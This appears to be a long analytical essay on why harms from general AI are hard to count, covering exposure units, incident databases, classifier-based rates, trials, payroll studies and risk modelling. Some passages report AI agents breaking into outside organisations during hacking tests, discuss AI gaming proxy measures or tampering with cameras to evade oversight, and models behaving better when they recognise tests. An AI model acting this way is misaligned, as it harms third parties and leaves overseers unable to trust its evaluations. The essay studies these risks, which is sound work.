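Some harms are neither rare nor slow, but people can't agree on how to count them. Ziosi and colleagues include discrimination and human rights violations in this group, and report that such harms are hard to estimate clearly even when analysts use broad categories instead of numbers.

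Two auditors can have the same complete data about a hiring tool and still disagree about whether it did harm. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women have the qualifications the employer asked for. The tool selects exactly those 80 people. One auditor finds that it made no mistakes. The other finds that it selected women only 60% as often as men, and asks whether the job needs those qualifications. Collecting more data would not settle the argument. The auditors might also disagree about what counts as one harm. If forty employers use the same tool and it wrongly rejects the same woman forty times, one auditor might count forty harms and the other might count one person excluded from her profession.

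Some researchers have proposed thresholds for harms such as deception and discrimination, while others doubt that risk management terms suit such harms. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI avoids the dispute by allowing several formats. A developer can describe a risk with a word such as "moderate", place it on a grid of likelihood and impact, or give a probability of a loss in euros. Ziosi and colleagues find little specific guidance on how to describe risks in these ways without hiding the uncertainty. A figure in euros is easy to compare with others, but it can look far more precise than the evidence behind it.

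They say loss of control is hard to estimate for a different reason, which is that there are no relevant historical data. Most people would recognise an AI system that nobody could stop as a disaster. With discrimination, there are many past cases but no agreement on how to add them up.

### Incidents per what?

Calculating the rate of a harm requires a measure of exposure, even when everyone can see the harm and agrees on it. A robotaxi's maker can use miles driven because the car has one job. The same language model might write a birthday poem for one customer and manage a company's servers for another, so there is no obvious unit for counting its use.

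The invented figures below describe an AI assistant that sometimes deletes its users' files by mistake. An agent-hour is one hour of work by one copy of the assistant acting on its own.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 60 | 120 | +100% |
| Users | 10 million | 15 million | +50% |
| Conversations | 600 million | 2 billion | +233% |
| Agent-hours | 3 million | 30 million | +900% |
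| Incidents per million users | 6 | 8 | +33% |
| Incidents per million conversations | 0.10 | 0.06 | −40% |
| Incidents per million agent-hours | 20 | 4 | −80% |

The developer can truthfully report that incidents became 80% rarer, while a critic can point out that each user's risk of losing a file rose by a third. The risk per user rose because users gave the assistant more work in the second year. Neither figure shows whether the assistant became safer at any given job, because the mix of jobs also changed.

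Agent-hours are an especially unreliable unit. If a new version of an agent does the same jobs twice as fast and makes the same mistakes, its incident rate per hour doubles, though nobody is worse off. Miles are also an imperfect unit, since a mile of freeway is safer than a mile of city street. But analysts can compare robotaxis with human drivers by matching the roads they drive on.

The model's developer may not know what jobs the model is used for. Ziosi and colleagues explain that other companies adapt frontier models and build them into their own products, and that there is no standard way to list which products depend on which model. Some developers publish summaries of how people use their models. Otherwise, researchers mostly have to reconstruct usage from voluntary reports, surveys and public registers. Most robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage either, but they could do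 so immediately, while an AI developer would first have to decide what to count.

The difficulty largely disappears when a general model has a fixed job. A shop that uses an agent only to process refunds can count wrong refunds per thousand requests and compare that rate with its staff's. Premise 2 claims that people do not, and often could not, measure the outcomes of general AI as they measure crashes. This claim is therefore much stronger for a model as a whole than for many of its uses.

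### What incident databases can count

Several organisations collect reports of AI going wrong. The AI Incident Database relies largely on news stories that people submit, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents in the news. Ziosi and colleagues compare both with reporting systems in aviation and cybersecurity, but point out that participation is voluntary and that the databases don't work together. Adding up their totals would count some incidents twice.

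Suppose *h* is the true rate of harm, *E* is the exposure and *r* is the share of harmful incidents that someone reports. The number of reports is

*R* = *h* × *E* × *r*

A database supplies only the number of reports. If reports double in a year, the technology may have become twice as dangerous. But if use also doubled and journalists became three times as likely to cover each incident, the true rate of incidents per use fell by two thirds.

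The same equation applies to crashes, but researchers can estimate both *E* and *r* for human drivers and for Waymo. For general AI, both numbers are usually missing. A law requiring companies to report incidents would make *r* more predictable, but analysts would still not know the exposure, *E*.

News reports also favour harms that can be traced to a specific incident. Journalists would report an agent that wipes a company's database, and they might report one user's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. They would not report the 100,000 extra cases of depression in the earlier example, because nobody could tell which cases were the extra ones. A growing incident database can therefore give investigators good evidence that a certain failure is possible, and of how it happens, while containing almost nothing about the harms that premise 2 describes.

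### When the measure improves and the outcome doesn't

Better measurement may also stop working once powerful systems learn to raise a score without improving what it is meant to measure. *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how this could happen. Its author, Paul Christiano, works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

Christiano argues that a campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can use trial and error, testing many messages and keeping the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society Bob wants can't use trial and error, because no quick result shows which advice was good. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to help people much more with tasks like the campaigner's.

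Problems arise when a measurable goal stands in for one that people can't measure. Police can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging victims from reporting them. A company can raise its profits by serving its customers or by manipulating them. A system that searches for any way to improve the measure will use both kinds of method, and as it becomes more powerful it will find more of the harmful kind. People can notice this and fix the measure for a while, but Christiano thinks the job will eventually become too complicated for them. He doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer.

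In the discussion below the essay, Christiano imagines AI systems trained to produce results that look acceptable to people on video. The videos would still look fine after humans had lost the ability to steer society. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, asks why such a system would not just tamper with the camera, a possibility Christiano had raised in earlier work. Christiano replies that most ways of tampering would leave hints along the way that a weaker AI could detect, though he expects this defence to fail eventually.

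Shulman mainly objects that the slow decline would not last. People with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo the damage, and people who could no longer undo it would soon lose control completely. Christiano concedes that his account is misleading about timing and that the gradual phase might be brief. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a later blog post, questions whether the gradual phase is likely enough to worry about, but does not claim that any of the objections is decisive.

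Nobody in this debate has data that could settle it. But Shulman's version is hardly more comforting than Christiano's for counting harms. If Shulman is right, people either fix the problem or face a sudden disaster, and the measures could look healthy until shortly before the disaster. Christiano adds that people who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them about the largest.

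His examples, however, don't distinguish general AI from narrower fields. One of them is profit, and banks had already shown that return on equity can rise while the business gets worse. More capable AI would make this old problem in finance harder to correct.

### Gradual disempowerment

In Christiano's account, AI systems pursue the wrong goals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if each system did what its owner asked.

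Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people because people vote, choose what to buy and do the work these institutions depend on. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and about 60% of output goes to pay workers, a share that has changed little in over a century. If AI did the work more cheaply, companies would no longer need employees, and governments could live on taxes from AI companies. They compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens. Each loss of influence would make the next more likely, because companies that had grown rich from AI could use their money to change laws and public opinion. In the worst case, people would be unable to get even food and shelter.

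People could have steadily less say in what the economy produces or how the state behaves while the usual statistics improve. Output would grow, crime might fall, public services might become more efficient, and people might even be richer than before.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that disempowerment is hard to measure, partly because there is often no external standard for how well a system such as an economy serves people. They still think researchers should try, and suggest tracking the share of output that AI produces, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how much popular culture comes from AI. A statistical office could count most of these if companies had to report them. They would be proxies for disempowerment, since a haulage firm can let software choose its routes without anyone losing much that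 matters, but a steady rise in all of them would be hard to dismiss.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out people who fight back. English textile workers, for example, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI in 2023. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China because their institutions differ. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that governments with AI surveillance could stop protests before they had any effect, and that countries or companies that held back on AI would fall behind their competitors.

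If Jedlička is right, the harm should also be easier to detect. Strikes and riots have dates, and researchers could compare populations in different regions. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, finds the argument convincing mainly where AI systems seek power for themselves or a small group of people gains it. Such harm should also be easier to detect, because investigators would have someone or something to trace it to, unless the culprits hid it well.

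People also disagree about whether a peaceful loss of power would be a harm. In a reply to Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett suggests that such a loss might be good from an impartial point of view. He compares humanity with the aristocracy, which lost influence after the industrial revolution, a change that most people today don't regret. Many readers will think the comparison fails because the aristocrats' successors were other human beings. But a perfect record of who made which decisions would not settle this disagreement, just as complete data did not settle the argument about the hiring tool.

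### Intrusions with dates and victims

Other harms from general AI are as easy to identify as a car crash. On 11 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents began an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack continued until 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it three days later. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

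Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) also reports that malware from one model ran on 15 systems.

Investigators knew the victims and dates of these intrusions and could read the agents' messages. The harms were not diffuse, so nobody needed to compare populations to find them. Premise 2 is false for intrusions like these, at least when it comes to seeing the harm and tracing it to a system.

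The rate of such attacks is hard to calculate. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as 700, depending on whether the unit is the attack or the agent. The 700 agents were also communicating with one another, so counting each one separately would not give 700 independent events. Analysts would also need to know how many similar tests had ended without a break-in, or how many hours the agents had worked. Even then, the rate would describe tests of hacking ability, which are a poor guide to how often an agent booking someone's holiday would carry out such an attack.

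### What crash rates and profits leave out

People who defend premise 2 usually compare the least visible harms of general AI with the best-recorded harms of driving and finance. But driving and finance also cause harm that their standard measures miss.

From the 1920s, oil companies added lead to petrol to make engines run better. Car exhaust spread the lead through city air, and it damaged children's developing brains. This harm could not appear in crash records, and parents could not trace a child's trouble at school to a particular car. The harm was diffuse and delayed, and how to measure it was open to dispute, since many studies relied on IQ scores. Researchers still found it by measuring the lead in children's blood and comparing children with more and less exposure. Governments took decades to act on the evidence, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in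 2021.

For years, banks in Britain sold borrowers insurance that was supposed to cover their repayments if they fell ill or lost their jobs. Many customers didn't need it or could never have made a successful claim, and some didn't know they had bought it. Most lost modest sums, so few had much reason to investigate. The banks recorded the money as income, but after a huge number of complaints they had to repay tens of billions of pounds.

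## What has been measured about general AI

A chatbot's developer can examine what customers wrote and how the chatbot replied, without waiting for complaints. Developers have begun to use these records to calculate rates of possible harm. Other researchers have run experiments with volunteers or studied payroll data. Together, they have measured several things that premise 2 suggests can't be measured, though none of the results is as solid as Waymo's injury rate.

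### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT's users

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The table shows these estimates. The last column assumes 800 million weekly users, a figure that Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* attributes to OpenAI's chief executive.

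| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, and the message figure for suicide also covers vaguer signs of suicidal thoughts.

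These figures have a clear measure of exposure, which most incident databases lack. But they don't measure how much harm ChatGPT caused. People had psychosis and suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed, and talking to one may have made some of the 1.2 million safer.

### How a classifier produces a rate

Developers can't read hundreds of millions of conversations, so they use a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. People define the sign they are looking for and label some examples. The developer then runs the classifier on real conversations, checks a sample of its answers against human judgement, and divides the number of flagged users by the total number of users.

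When the sign is rare, even a very accurate classifier can give a badly wrong rate. If *p* is the true share of users in crisis, *s* is the share of them that the classifier finds and *f* is the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake, the share it flags is

*q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose that 500 in every million users are in crisis, and that the classifier finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would then flag 450 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. The developer would report a rate of 0.145%, almost three times the true rate of 0.05%. More than two thirds of the flagged users would not be in crisis, even though the classifier would classify about 99.9% of all users correctly.

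OpenAI acknowledges the problem. It compares its task to testing for a rare disease, and explains that it has to accept some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for them by rearranging the formula:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The correction is very sensitive to *f*. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of cases and flags 0.15% of users. The true rate is then 0.11% if *f* is 0.05%, and zero if *f* is 0.15%. Estimating an *f* of about 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points would require checking roughly 96,000 users who were not in crisis.

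Having clinicians read a sample of the flagged cases is cheaper. If 31% turn out to be real, the analyst can multiply the flagged total by 0.31. This corrects the total for false alarms but not for cases the classifier missed. Clinicians also disagree with one another. When they judged ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

False alarms can also make a change look smaller than it is. If the true rate in the example doubled from 0.05% to 0.10%, the share flagged would rise from 0.145% to 0.19%, an increase of less than a third. The share would still move in the right direction, provided the developer kept the same classifier and definitions. However, OpenAI warns that its methods will change and that later figures may not be comparable with these.

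### Conversations that may weaken judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines whether chatbots lead people to form false beliefs, or to make judgements and decisions that don't reflect their own values. This is an individual form of the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear for society as a whole. Anthropic staff and two outside researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025.

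A small language model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. One scale was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which is severe if, for example, Claude confirms a user's delusion that the government is plotting against them. The researchers found severe potential for this distortion in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

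That figure is close to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania, but the two can't be compared. It measures what the chatbot did, as a share of conversations, while OpenAI's figure measures the user's condition, as a share of weekly users.

The rate also varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software. If more people used Claude for programming, the overall rate would fall even if conversations about relationships were as risky as before.

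Sharma and colleagues compare potential harm with the power a doctor has over a patient, which the doctor may use well, so they also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% the user had acted against their own values. Some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, and one cluster of these conversations included the remark "it wasn't me".

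The researchers think these two rates are probably too low, because few people return to the same conversation to report a regret. But false alarms would make the rates too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged only one conversation in 5,000, those errors would make up about 40% of the 0.048% rate. The published interval of 0.045% to 0.052% accounts for chance but not for such errors. In validation tests, the classifier's rating was within one grade of the human rating more than 95% of the time. But the scale has only four grades, and a moderate case rated severe counts as a success by this measure. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating the results as precise rates.

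The results on user approval don't depend on such precision. Claude's users can rate a conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval fell below average when users had acted against their values, probably because many of them said so. Customer satisfaction would therefore be a poor measure of this harm, and training models to maximise satisfaction could make the harm more common.

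Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that the potential for distortion became more common. This was partly because people talked more about personal matters, but the rate also rose within those topics. The rise could still reflect a change in who leaves ratings. If chatbots make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people may leave ratings to complain about them, so troubling personal conversations would make up a larger share of the sample. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

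### Experiments with chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 participants to a text chatbot or one of two voice chatbots, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), explains that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology registered their research questions in advance and measured loneliness and dependence with standard questionnaires.

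In a randomized trial of chatbot use, people assigned to discuss personal topics became slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended conversations, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. The topic probably caused these differences, because it was assigned at random. The trial's most worrying result is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is weaker evidence that the chatbot caused harm, because people chose how much to use it and the loneliness may have come first.

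The trial compared kinds of chatbot with one another, so it can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than using none. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) criticizes earlier research on ChatGPT for this limitation, because loneliness might have changed over the same weeks without chatbot use.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a later experiment that varied the suspected cause more directly. Researchers adjusted how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user and randomly assigned people to different settings. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Their sadness grew by about two percentage points a week on average, and grew faster with models that sought a relationship. Attachment was highest at a moderate setting.

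These trials show that researchers can measure emotional reliance, one of the diffuse harms that people often call unmeasurable, and can trace part of it to a chatbot's design, at least over a month. They don't show whether attachment formed in that time leads to isolation lasting years.

### Experiments in the laboratory and at work

A trial can also measure one step towards a disaster that has never happened. Many people worry that language models could help someone with no training to make a biological weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models. The novices had eight weeks in a real laboratory to learn techniques that someone would need to build a virus from its genetic sequence, and they tried to produce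 a type of virus used in gene therapy. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

The central sequence had three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no language models (6.6%). The researchers had expected about 40% and 19%, respectively. The result is no evidence that the models helped, and only weak evidence that they didn't, because so few people succeeded. The 95% interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

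If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 400 people in each group, according to the formula used earlier for depression, and all of them would have to spend eight weeks in a laboratory.

Some results suggested a smaller benefit. With language models, 69% of people succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with language models also got further through almost every task. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that language models made success 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

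The trial ended in August 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models. The participants also had equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but did not control the design.

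Another trial, from METR, raises doubts about measuring AI's effects by asking the people who use it. METR had experienced programmers list tasks from their own projects, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. In early 2025, the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%, yet the programmers believed that AI had made them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*). METR (2025) considered the conclusion that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" more robust than the conclusion that AI slows programmers down.

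Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten programmers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR believes the true saving is probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had left some tasks out of the experiment because they might have had to do them by hand.

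Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take an hour, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the rest. It saves her a quarter of her time. If she leaves those five out of a trial, the trial will show no saving. Researchers studying harm could face the same problem, because the people who depend most on a chatbot may be the least willing to join a group that has to give it up.

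### Fewer jobs for young workers

Economists can't randomly assign AI to half an economy, so they compare jobs that AI could affect more with jobs it could affect less. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, and followed employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

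The researchers found no widespread loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The harm is diffuse because there are no dismissals to investigate, and an applicant who hears nothing can't tell whether AI was the reason.

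The cause of the fall in junior hiring is in dispute. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that much of it is due to remote work, which makes new staff harder to supervise and teach. They studied 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries. Analysed separately, AI and remote work each seemed to explain a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they were analysed together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often too small to distinguish from zero.

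The two explanations are hard to separate because they apply to largely the same jobs. Software developers can work from home and use AI, while electricians can do little of either. The correlation between the two rankings of occupations is 0.77, so they share roughly 59% of their variation (0.77 squared), and only the remaining 41% can help to separate the explanations. Payroll records for millions more workers would be of limited help, because those workers would mostly be in the same 600 or so occupations.

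Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the rival explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. Before any adjustment, young people's employment had grown 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for remote work reduced the difference only to 15.2 points. Adjusting also for education and each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates reduced it to 8.0 points, with a 95% interval from a 19-point shortfall to a 3-point advantage. That last adjustment may remove too much, because if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn at college, adjusting for education would also remove part of AI's effect.

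Other researchers doubt the AI explanation too. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called it flawed in a response to an earlier version of the payroll study. The economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in jobs suited to remote work but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026). Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* reports that the share of junior hires began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out.

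AI therefore can't have started the decline, but it could have prolonged it. The gap measured by Brynjolfsson and colleagues widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, and the losses were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. Remote work alone wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. Lambert and Schindler say they have not ruled out strong effects of AI on employment. The cause affects what governments and employers should do, because better management could solve many of the problems of remote work but would not bring back tasks that AI has taken over.

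### Test scores

Developers also test their models before release, which is much faster than running a trial or an employment study. A test score is a proxy for what will happen in use, and the two can differ widely, as they did in Hong and colleagues' trial. Leading language models had outscored experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. But the novices who used them in the trial often received incorrect genetic sequences and lists of materials, and may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

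OpenAI's figures on mental health allow a more direct comparison because the company measured the same update in three ways. On its automated test of conversations about psychosis and similar conditions, the older version of GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT, scored 27% and the new version scored 92%. Unacceptable replies therefore fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The table compares such reductions on the automated test with OpenAI's estimates for real conversations and with clinicians' ratings.

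| Reduction in unacceptable replies | Automated test | Real conversations | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | 80% | 42% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older one, so their column has a different starting point. The other two columns share a starting point, and comparing them shows that the test overstated the improvement in two of the three areas. The model improved by all three methods, which is useful to know before release, but the scores don't measure how often it still fails real users. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations for the test and says the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

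Tests become even less reliable if a model can recognise them and behaves better when it does. Suppose a model would give dangerous advice in 10% of real cases, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers would measure a failure rate of 2%. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would stay near 2%. Drivers who slow down for speed cameras cause a similar problem, but researchers can later check their driving against crash records.

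### Who could check the results

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each method meets the seven conditions for using a count as the basis for a claim about future safety.

| Condition | Classified conversations | Randomised trials | Payroll records | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can define and see the harm | Partly | Mostly | Yes | No |
| They can trace it to the system | Rarely | Yes | Disputed | Only failures in the test |
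| They know the exposure | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only in the test |
| It happens often enough | Yes | Not if rare | Yes | Yes |
| The news arrives soon enough | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| The record resembles the future | Partly | Partly | Partly | Doubtful |
| The count is hard to manipulate | No | Mostly | Yes | No |

Conversations sorted by a classifier do poorly on the last condition because the developer writes the definitions, runs the classifier and decides what to publish. Anthropic has released its classifier's instructions, so another company could apply them to its own chatbot. But nobody outside Anthropic can rerun them on the same 1.5 million conversations, whereas IIHS could recount Waymo's crashes from public reports. METR has published the data from both of its trials. The payroll records belong to ADP, a payroll firm that does not develop frontier models, and Brynjolfsson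 and colleagues publish regular updates from them.

Trials can establish causes but involve only hundreds of people, and developers' records of hundreds of millions of people rarely show what caused what. A developer could combine the two methods by randomly giving some users a more cautious version of its chatbot and asking users of both versions about their health for a year. Detecting the small rise in depression in the previous section's example would require two groups of 750,000 people each, together less than 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The trial would need their consent, and it could compare only one version of the chatbot with another. Outside researchers couldn't run it without the developer's help.

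## Estimating harms that have no record

Trials, payroll records and classified conversations measure things that are already happening. They can't give the rate of a disaster that has never occurred, such as an epidemic someone started with AI's help, so Premise 2 is true of such disasters. But people in established industries also have to judge harms that have no record. The designers of the first nuclear power stations had no history of meltdowns, and every new type of airliner enters service with no crash record of its own.

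### One failure in a billion hours

Testing alone can't feasibly show that an aircraft meets the standard of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. For 95% confidence, a thousand aircraft would have to fly day and night for about 340 years without such a failure.

Engineers have looked for ways to shorten the test. Butler and Finelli examined two for NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The first is to track how the time between failures grows as programmers fix bugs, then extend the trend. Suppose a program fails after 10 hours, then after another 100, then another 1,000. To reach a billion hours, an engineer would have to assume that the trend continues for six more tenfold steps that no one has observed. Butler and Finelli concluded that such models don't remove the need for excessive testing.

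The other shortcut is redundancy. If three teams write three programs for the same job, and each program fails in one hour out of 1,000, all three should fail together in one hour out of a billion. Engineers could check each program's failure rate within months. But the calculation assumes that the programs fail independently, and programmers who work separately can make mistakes on the same difficult case. If only 1% of one program's failures come from a problem that makes all three fail, they will fail together 10,000 times more often than calculated. In an earlier version of the paper, Butler and Finelli explain that experiments can't establish independence at this level of reliability. Engineers would have to watch for joint failures that should happen once in a billion hours, which is the test that redundancy was meant to avoid.

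Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found that combining test results, design analysis and evidence of good engineering practice lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability than testing alone, but still not the ultrahigh levels they need to show.

Regulators therefore certify airliners on other evidence, and they treat hardware and software differently. Pumps and sensors fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates. Engineers then work out which combinations of failures would bring down the aircraft and calculate how likely each is. A design rule also forbids any arrangement in which a single failure would be catastrophic.

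Regulators judge software mainly by how the manufacturer wrote and checked it, and they expect more checks when a failure would have worse consequences. For the most critical software, programmers have to trace the code back to stated requirements and show that their tests exercise every decision in it. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, gives no guidance on predicting a program's failure rate from how it was developed. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recall that the regulator certified the Airbus A320 although its head of avionics said that nobody could fully verify the aircraft's software.

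For software, one failure in a billion hours is a design target that nobody has confirmed by measurement. The method has a good record overall, but it depends on analysts identifying the hazards correctly. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. The company's analysis assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

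Other industries, like aviation, rely on more than measured rates. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. Developers of general AI and makers of driverless cars can rarely offer such guarantees, because both rely on neural networks that nobody fully understands.

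### Building an estimate from its parts

When nobody can measure the rate of a disaster, analysts can break the disaster into steps and estimate each one, as the nuclear industry has long done. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step version of this approach for general AI, with cyberattacks as the test case. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit.

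1. Choose the scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gave them 560 possibilities, most of which they discarded as implausible or less important.
2. Break each scenario into four inputs, which are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate each input without AI, using past incidents and the advice of security experts.
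4. Choose test tasks that indicate how much an AI system could help an attacker.
5. Ask experts what each input would be if a given task were the hardest that the attacker's AI could perform.
6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total damage.

The basic calculation is

annual damage = attackers × attempts × chance of success × damage per success

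Suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The annual damage is $20 million. If AI raised each of these four numbers by 50%, the damage would rise to about $101 million. If one expert's estimate of every number were twice another's, their estimates of the total would differ by a factor of 16.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They asked 43 security experts to take part, and nine agreed. These experts considered only one scenario, in which criminals lock the files of a small or medium-sized business and demand a ransom. For each input, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their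 answers at an online workshop and revised them.

The experts disagreed much less about probabilities than about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert's figure was only a third of the estimate without AI, which the expert seems to have overlooked.

The researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts for the other eight scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, which the human experts also assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of how much AI would increase the total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

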